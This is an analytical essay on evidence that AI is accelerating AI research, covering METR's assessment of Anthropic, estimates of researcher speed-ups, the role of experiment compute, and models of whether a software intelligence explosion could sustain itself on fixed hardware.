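A doubling was still more than many informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast that progress this year would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. In April, Anthropic itself had estimated that the speedup from AI was well short of a sustained doubling. A system card from about six weeks before METR's assessment gave a figure of at least 1.5 times.

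In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models available on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

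That threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up research labour by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more by reversing the usual calculation, starting from the speedup in overall progress and working back to the speedup in research labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

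Models improve because companies use more training compute and because their software gets better. Suppose software supplied two thirds of the old pace of improvement and training compute the other third. To double that pace while training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software would have to supply five thirds of the old pace, 2.5 times as much as before. If software had supplied only half of the old pace, it would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

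Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally for software progress. With experiment compute unchanged, the square-root rule means labour must have become four to nine times as fast.

A final adjustment raises the figure to perhaps ten. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Companies used to make up for this by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. A company that keeps up a faster pace without buying chips any faster needs AI's contribution to keep growing, and by October 2026 Anthropic had been moving faster for months.

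The estimated tenfold gain is in how fast each researcher works, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched it with any amount of hiring. Anthropic's staff informally give a similar figure, saying that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

The agreement is encouraging but weak, because small changes in the overall speed-up become large ones by the end of the calculation. If software accounted for two thirds of the earlier pace of progress, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress becomes 2 to 16 for labour, before the final adjustment. The figure of 1.4 for all developers gives 2.6.

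Staff can also be badly wrong about their own productivity. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff have had far more practice with far better models, but in its May review METR still thought a survey of them provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed it.

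In July, Thomas Kwa, also at METR, had approached the question using Anthropic's figures on code output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Researchers may also have changed how much of their time they spend coding, so coding itself may not be eight times as fast, but Kwa found that this hardly matters. The table applies his formula to the eightfold increase, assuming coding used to take half of a researcher's time.

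| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

If coding and other research work are complements, researchers spend less of their time coding, so coding must have become extremely fast to produce that much code. If they are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all day coding, so a smaller gain in coding speed is enough. The researcher speed-up is almost the same in both cases.

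The result is much more sensitive to how useful the new code is. Programmers in METR's trial wrote about 1.8 times as many lines of code for their tasks when they could use AI, though the estimate is imprecise. If Anthropic's code is padded to that extent, the researcher speed-up falls to 2.1. A colleague of Kwa's thought it possible that researchers were producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code once low-value code is also excluded, which would make them 1.6 times as fast. Kwa's own central estimate of the speed-up, for coding agents alone, is about 2.5.

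Anthropic's code output also rose gradually, to 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend, Kwa's formula with σ = 1 and Greenblatt's exponents implies that overall progress would have been about 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 times as fast in those quarters. The average is 1.4, even if padded or useless code is counted in full. That matches METR's estimate for all developers but is well below the 1.9 for Anthropic. Faster coding could therefore explain only part of Anthropic's acceleration. The rest would have to come from AI's help with other work, more experiments, or causes unrelated to AI.

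### How much of the credit belongs to compute

Karthik Tadepalli thinks more experiments explain a large part of it. When AI makes researchers more productive, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, because the company has more ideas and code ready to test. A company that manages its budget well will therefore buy more compute for experiments or shift it from other uses. Tadepalli argues that METR's 80% figure leaves out this response or attributes its effects to AI.

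The calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If an extra chip always costs the same, a company whose labour becomes 2.5 times as productive should also use 2.5 times as much experiment compute. Software progress then becomes 2.5 times as fast, and on a log scale AI accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions gives 44% of the total acceleration for AI and 36% for compute. The remaining 20% is the part METR didn't attribute to AI.

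This would also change Cotra's inference. If experiment compute rose in step with labour, labour would need to be only two to three times as fast to double overall progress, rather than the four to nine times Cotra calculated. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 would be enough, and the staff's estimate of 12 would be much too high.

Even a small increase in experiment compute reduces the labour speedup needed to explain faster software progress. The table assumes that software progress is now 2.5 times as fast and that labour and compute have equal weights. It shows how much faster labour must have become for different increases in experiment compute above its earlier trend.

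| Experiment compute relative to its earlier trend | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 6.3× | 11× | no amount is enough |
| 1.5× | 4.2× | 4.8× | 7.5× |
| 2× | 3.1× | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, written two weeks before Tadepalli's article, draws a conclusion that depends on the first row. Davidson says that growth in labour has accelerated while growth in compute has not, so a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks, in which faster growth in one input achieves little unless the other keeps up. Davidson still thinks that a shortage of compute could start to matter somewhat later.

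If experiment compute stayed on trend, Davidson is right that a σ of 0.5 can't explain what happened. But if it rose to just 1.5 times its trend, a σ of 0.5 does fit, with a smaller gain in labour than Anthropic's staff have reported. So we can't learn much about σ from the most informative case yet of AI speeding up AI research unless we know how much compute went into experiments.

METR's public findings don't give that amount. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's article, lists only two relevant statements from METR's assessment. First, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which leaves open faster growth in experiment compute. Second, it expected no bottleneck in experiment compute over the next year. Tadepalli thinks this forecast is correct because Anthropic can buy more compute. Some of METR's interviews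 point the same way. One researcher described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and others said they now try many more experiments at once.

Anthropic's finances offer rough support for Davidson's view. As noted earlier, the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and at least $5.9 billion, two thirds of its compute bill, in the first half of 2026. The midpoints of those periods are nine months apart, so spending on R&D compute was growing about fourfold a year. Anthropic's total compute spending had already been growing at about that rate.

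Anthropic would have had to increase its experiment compute about tenfold within a year to reach 2.5 times the trend. The spending figures show no sign of an increase that large. A smaller rise above trend is quite possible, since R&D's share of compute seems to have gone up from about 60% to at least two thirds, and the company may have moved chips from training runs to experiments. The figures also stop in June, before the most recent models.

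Tadepalli's assumption that extra compute always costs the same is probably false, as the article acknowledges. To expand its experiments, Anthropic has to get more chips in a tight market or divert them from serving customers and training its next model. The more steeply the cost rises, the less compute the company will add and the more of the credit AI deserves. AI would get 80% of the credit it shares with compute only if the cost of another chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute. In that case, a company whose researchers became ten times as productive would only double its experiments.

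If labour and compute are complements, AI's share of that credit stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with every doubling. A company whose labour improves then has more reason to buy chips, even at a high price.

Perhaps Anthropic could not move chips around fast enough. Tadepalli calculates that AI would get 80% of the shared credit if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment, but finds so small an adjustment hard to believe after a full year, because leading companies constantly reconsider their use of compute. Given the spending figures, a partial adjustment looks more likely than Tadepalli thinks. Orders for chips and data centres take a long time to fill, so a company with good reasons to want ten times as many chips may be unable to get them.

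The weights could also be wrong. A much larger exponent on labour would attribute more of the acceleration to AI, but AI companies spend more on R&D compute than on staff, which suggests a smaller exponent. If the exponents were 0.35 for labour and 0.65 for compute, AI would account for 28% of the acceleration and compute for 52%.

Tadepalli's charitable reading is that METR credited AI with the effects of the extra experiments because Anthropic would have had little use for them without AI. That is a reasonable way to judge what caused the acceleration, but it doesn't show how fast research would go on a fixed number of chips. If labour and experiment compute had both risen to 2.5 times their trends, software progress would have been 2.5 times as fast, but only 1.7 times as fast if labour alone had risen that much.

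Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its experiment compute grew from 2024 to 2026. It has proposed that companies regularly report how they allocate compute, and it wants outside evaluators with access to internal data to verify such measurements. So far it has published data for only one point in time, which can't show whether growth sped up.

### What this means for limits on research compute

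Tadepalli concludes that the result strengthens the case for rules that restrict R&D compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes one such rule. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Companies would then move compute from research on more capable models to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

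In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%. If its experiment compute falls in proportion, software progress slows to about 58% of its previous pace under Greenblatt's formula. If AI has already made labour ten times as fast and ρ is −0.4, progress slows to about 40% of its previous pace, because experiments are then scarcer relative to labour and losing them slows progress more.

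These effects depend on how important experiments are now, and very little on what caused last year's acceleration. Under Greenblatt's formula, the cap would slow software progress by the same proportion even if Anthropic's extra speed had come entirely from AI labour. Tadepalli's history would strengthen the case for the rule mainly by showing that companies respond to better AI by running more experiments, which the cap would prevent.

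### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

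AI can evidently write most of a company's code without doubling the company's pace. This may not be a good test of whether experiments set the pace, because about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute, so research labour may not have grown enough. Google DeepMind also didn't hold experiment compute constant, and its explanation for Argon doesn't separate experiments from larger training runs.

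The company's account also changed within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said that AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true if the effect was recent or if it helped to keep up a pace that would otherwise have fallen. A steadily rising index is firmer evidence than a remark in an interview, but we can't use it to tell which of these explanations is right.

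### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published losses from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same unseen code from OpenAI's own projects. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under scaling laws, improvement would normally slow over time, because each equal reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute.

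The sevenfold figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company trains a larger model with existing methods, and the fit doesn't adjust for how much compute each model used. The amount of compute used for experiments probably wasn't constant either, since OpenAI's total computing capacity had been growing rapidly, but the published losses don't show how much of that capacity went to experiments.

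In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw proposes an explanation that doesn't involve help from AI. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used chips it had already accumulated to train larger models in quick succession. gw notes that OpenAI was widely reported to have had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

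A delay of this kind would make the old trend too flat and the new one too steep. On METR's two lines, the loss fell by about 0.16 between February 2024 and November 2026. If OpenAI had made that progress evenly, the rate would be about 0.06 a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier rate rather than seven times. That would still be an acceleration, but larger training runs could explain much of it. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it.

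In response, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, who led the early work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, while the reasoning model o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

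Improvement in OpenAI's losses and in Anthropic's index can therefore speed up at different times and for different reasons. Most of the gain from reasoning models would not have shown up in loss, while a capability index combines gains from both stages of training. Separating the effect of AI labour from that of more chips would require OpenAI to publish the training compute for each of the 13 models and the experiment compute used to develop them.

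## Whether a speed-up can sustain itself on fixed hardware

A company whose AI doubles the pace of research might stay at the new pace, or slow down again once it has used up the easy ideas. It might also keep getting faster, because better models can do better research, which produces still better models. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration if it needs no growth in compute or human staff. METR measured a doubled pace at Anthropic, but this doesn't show which outcome to expect, because Anthropic kept adding chips.

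### The growth equation

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* describes software progress with this equation:

rise in A per year = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is software efficiency. F is the production function from earlier, which combines experiment compute (K) and research labour (L) into research effort. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress, and if λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies progress by only about 1.4. The exponent φ describes how hard new improvements are to find. If φ is 1, a constant effort raises efficiency by the same percentage every year, and if φ is lower, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The constant θ sets the overall scale.

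Once AI can do all the research, labour also depends on the software:

L = H + A × (chips running AI researchers) ÷ c

H is human labour, and c is the compute that one AI researcher would need if A were 1. When A doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The AI researchers soon far outnumber the humans, and from then on L grows in proportion to A.

Dividing the growth equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ × A^(φ−1) × F^λ. As software improves, A^(φ−1) falls if ideas are getting harder to find, while F rises because there are more researchers. Progress accelerates if the rise in F^λ outweighs the fall in A^(φ−1), which depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments.

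If σ is below 1, F approaches a ceiling set by the fixed supply of experiments. The growth rate can then keep rising only if φ is above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a constant human staff.

If σ is exactly 1, F grows in proportion to A^(1−α), where α is the weight on compute. The condition for explosive growth is then φ + (1−α)λ > 1. If σ is above 1, labour can substitute for experiments, so F eventually grows in proportion to A and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1.

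### How large the returns to research are

Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, r = λ ÷ (1 − φ), called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose a company's software is the product of 1,000 researcher-years of work, and its AI researchers do another 1,000 in the next year, with no duplicated work and no need for experiments. If r is 1, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips run twice as many researchers. The next doubling of cumulative effort takes 2,000 researcher-years, which they also finish in a year, so the pace holds steady. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples, and four times as many researchers finish those 2,000 researcher-years in six months. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by only 41%, and the same work takes 17 months.

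If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1. If σ equals 1, r has to be above 1 ÷ (1 − α), which is 2 if labour and compute have equal weight and 3 if compute has two thirds of the weight. If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough while ideas keep getting harder to find.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, and Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision and 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

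The data behind these ranges are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by published work in each subfield, which misses ideas from other subfields. The transformer, for example, uses shortcuts between layers that researchers had developed for recognising images. They also had only average rates of software progress, so they assumed that progress had been steady. Chan and colleagues add that compute was growing quickly throughout, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from extra chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

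Chan and colleagues use the estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and 1 − φ is 1.01. The growth rate then rises with A^0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Progress is ten times as fast as at first after about 17 months and 8.5 doublings, when the software is some 360 times as efficient.

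The calculation uses a strangely high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. Whitfill and Wu assume that λ can't exceed 1. With the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes about two years if λ is 1 and about three if λ is 0.6. In the slower case, the software has to become a million times as efficient in that time.

Chan and colleagues also assume that no other bottleneck emerges, such as a shortage of experiments. If experiments have half the weight and their number stays fixed, the exponent on A becomes 0.5 × 1.40 − 1.01 = −0.31, so each doubling takes 24% longer than the last and the speed-up fades.

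### Whether better algorithms supply more experiments

Even on fixed hardware, more efficient training lets a company run more experiments on models of a given ability. If all useful experiments come to need less compute in this way, the number of experiments grows as fast as the number of researchers, and neither limits the other. In the equation, F then grows in proportion to A whatever the value of σ, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

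Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for some experiments but not others. Testing a new way to teach models to fix bugs requires a model that can already program, and the compute needed to train such a model keeps falling. But a team testing whether a new architecture still works at 10²³ operations has to run 10²³ operations, however good its other algorithms are. The number of near-frontier tests a team can run doesn't grow either, because, as Whitfill and Wu note, better algorithms improve research runs and training runs equally.

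If software becomes four times as efficient, the same chips might run four times as many useful tests, no more than before, or something in between, such as twice as many. The table shows the r needed for progress to accelerate in each case, with equal weights on labour and experiments at σ = 1.

| | Four times as many tests | Twice as many tests | No more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | above 1 | above 2 | impossible while ideas get harder to find |
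| σ equal to 1 | above 1 | above 1.3 | above 2 |
| σ above 1 | above 1 | above 1 | above 1 |

Reducing the compute each experiment needs therefore matters most if labour and experiments are complements. In that case, it can sustain the speed-up. But if the required size of a test grows even half as fast as efficiency (on a log scale), r has to be above 2 for this to happen, and none of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high.

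Estimates of r depend on how we count experiments. Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI, where staff had grown about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold, while they put software progress at threefold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, based on how AI companies divide their spending. Depending on the count, these figures imply very different returns on fixed chips, even if σ is 1 throughout. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1.

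| What limits research besides labour | Returns on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Compute, with experiments that never get cheaper | 0.32 |
| Compute, with experiments that get cheaper as algorithms improve | 0.58 |
| Near-frontier experiments, whose number stays constant | 1.3 |

The figure of 0.32 reflects Ho and Whitfill's own correction for the contribution of compute, which cuts r to a third of its uncorrected value. The correction also puts their estimates for all three subfields below 1.

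Reducing the compute each experiment needs raises the figure only to 0.58, because if better algorithms do this in future, they must have done it in the past as well. Past progress then took more experiments than the growth in chips suggests, so each experiment achieved less. When σ is 1, these compute savings can't turn a loop that fades into one that accelerates, since their benefit is already part of the historical rate of progress. They can do so only if σ is below 1, by raising the ceiling.

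The figure of 1.3 is surprising, because the need for near-frontier experiments is usually an argument against an explosion. But if past progress came with hardly any growth in the number of these experiments, the returns to researchers' work were high. High returns can sustain a speed-up on fixed hardware only if σ is about 1. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates puts σ near 0 for near-frontier experiments, in which case adding researchers would soon stop speeding up progress.

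All these results are sensitive to the rate of software progress. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, not threefold. At that rate, and with equal weights on labour and compute, the two lower figures rise to just above 1.

### When people still do part of the work

The growth equation assumes that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (by Tadepalli) assumes instead that people always do some tasks, although the share they do keeps shrinking. A speed-up can then sustain itself only if two conditions hold. AI has to need less compute per task over time, because otherwise automating more tasks only spreads the same chips more thinly. AI also has to take over new tasks quickly, because otherwise the people doing the remaining ones hold up everything else. Each condition has its own version of r, and both versions have to be above 1.

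For efficiency, Tadepalli compares how fast AI is getting cheaper to run, about 2.5-fold a year, with how fast research staff is growing, about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete in about half of attempts, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. That length has doubled about every four months since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of this progress due to larger training runs, the returns are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

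Both numbers are above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency is the lower of the two in 80%. An explosion might therefore start before AI can do every task, and the more likely obstacle is that AI doesn't get cheaper to run fast enough. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else in the model combined.

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out experiment compute. If experiments had half the weight and their number stayed fixed, the efficiency returns would have to be above 2 for the speed-up to sustain itself. Judging by the published range, returns are that high in only about 8% of the simulations.

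### Steps that have to follow one another

If a company has to wait for one result before choosing the next test, the wait limits its speed, even with plenty of chips and researchers. It could run the follow-up tests for every possible result in advance, but most of them would be wasted, and on fixed hardware they would take chips from other projects.

The growth equation puts no limit on how fast A can rise, given enough researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements.

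Trammell therefore adds another input, the technology for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results, such as software that lets a team of AI agents work on the same project. If this technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves slower than that but still faster than the software itself, an explosion happens more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

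AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, because new copies can start with everything the others know and share their code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, but hardly anyone has studied how much further the limit would rise after that. An inexpensive test would be to give increasingly large teams of AI agents the same amount of time to speed up the training of a small GPT-2 model, and record the team size at which extra agents stop helping.

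Final training runs are the longest wait. If r is 2 in the earlier example, successive doublings of research effort take twelve months, six months, three months and so on. The tenth would take about 17 hours, and infinitely many would fit into two years. But a new model can take three months or more to train. Ord (2026) proves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability can't go to infinity by a finite date unless the generation time, which is the time for one trip around the loop, shrinks towards zero fast enough.

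A minimum generation time still allows extremely fast progress. A company that trained a new generation every three months, each four times as efficient as the last, would improve its software 256-fold in a year. If each generation also brought a bigger proportional gain than the one before, progress would keep accelerating. Ord thinks progress will probably be exponential at human speed, then accelerate while generations get shorter, then become exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally plateau.

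Some loops are far shorter than three months. An AI can rewrite the program that manages its tools in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Companies can also keep improving a finished model with further rounds of training, although Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how far that can go.

More efficient training could also shorten training runs, but a company can't use the same gain to train a better model. If training becomes nine times as efficient, the company could train an equally able model in ten days instead of three months, or a much better one in three months. In one version of the forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), some software progress goes into shorter training runs, and the main conclusions still hold.

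### What the forecasts assume about chips

In the main version of that forecast, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, automation brings the same 900-fold increase in research labour as in Forethought's interviews, and compute then stays fixed. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of overall AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress on fixed chips would require six years' worth of software progress.

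The forecast combines three uncertain estimates. Automation initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The returns to research effort, already adjusted for fixed compute, are between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Software can improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits, a range based partly on guesses about how efficiently the human brain learns.

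Forethought reaches its median of 1.2 by making large adjustments to 1.4, an estimate from computer vision. It doubles this figure because better training makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, and raises it to 4 for improvements made after initial training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer discover methods that work only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen as software approached its limits. Without the doubling for smarter researchers, the same steps give about 0.6, at which progress would slow after the initial jump.

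Forethought disagrees with Ho and Whitfill most about experiments. To account for the lack of new compute, Forethought cuts the returns by only a quarter, partly because companies' growing stock of chips never let them run more near-frontier experiments. Ho and Whitfill cut them by two thirds. Forethought also assumes that σ is 1, so its forecast has no ceiling on how fast abundant labour can make progress. A σ well below 1 would rule out much of the top end of that forecast.

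A speed-up that fades can still produce large gains. In the earlier case, each doubling of efficiency takes 24% longer than the last. If automation first made progress eight times as fast, efficiency would double about 8.4 times in the first year, compared with 2.7 times at the normal rate. That is more than three years of normal software progress, although the pace would fall throughout the year.

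| Forecast | Hardware | Role of experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | fixed | left out | ten times the pace after 1.5 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | fixed | left out | explosion in 49% of simulations |
| Forethought | fixed | σ = 1 | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in one, 20% of over 10 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | speed-ups estimated for a given amount of compute | slow research down, by an amount based on interviews and guesses | software progress 5 times as fast with superhuman coders, 25 times with superhuman researchers |

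The multipliers of 5 and 25 in *AI 2027* describe the pace at particular levels of ability, so we can't compare them directly with Forethought's totals for a whole year. By a rough calculation, Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about the AI researchers' ability. In Forethought's model they start out no better than the people they replace, while *AI 2027* forecasts that better research taste will repeatedly multiply progress. The revised model from Kokotajlo and Lifland's group also includes research taste as a separate factor, which can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

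### If the number of chips keeps growing

Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips just as AI researchers make them more valuable. In the growth equation, more compute raises the ceiling at which the loop stops when σ is below 1. If experiments are the only limit on progress and compute for them grows fourfold a year, software efficiency eventually grows 4^r-fold a year, which is fourfold if r is 1 and about 5.3-fold if r is 1.2. Progress would then continue at a steady rate set by growth in the supply of chips.

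This assumes the extra chips allow more experiments. If research needs experiments near the scale of the largest training runs, and those runs grow as fast as the supply of chips, the larger runs give the company better models but its research doesn't speed up.

New chips would also add little to a sudden acceleration but much more to a slow one. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, it grows only 1.6-fold in four months but about sevenfold in 17 months. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would take 17 months to become ten times as fast. By the square-root rule, sevenfold growth in experiment compute would make progress about 2.7 times as fast as on fixed chips.

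Over several years, AI could also help pay for and build the chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add two feedback loops that the software-only models leave out. Advances in one field of research help other fields, and a richer economy can spend more on research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. They find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

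Six years is slow compared with the forecasts for software alone, but this route doesn't require AI companies to make do with their existing chips. It does depend on factories and power plants, and Ord notes that some hardware improvements, such as a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, take decades to develop. AI would have to shorten those development times too before hardware could improve nearly as fast as software.
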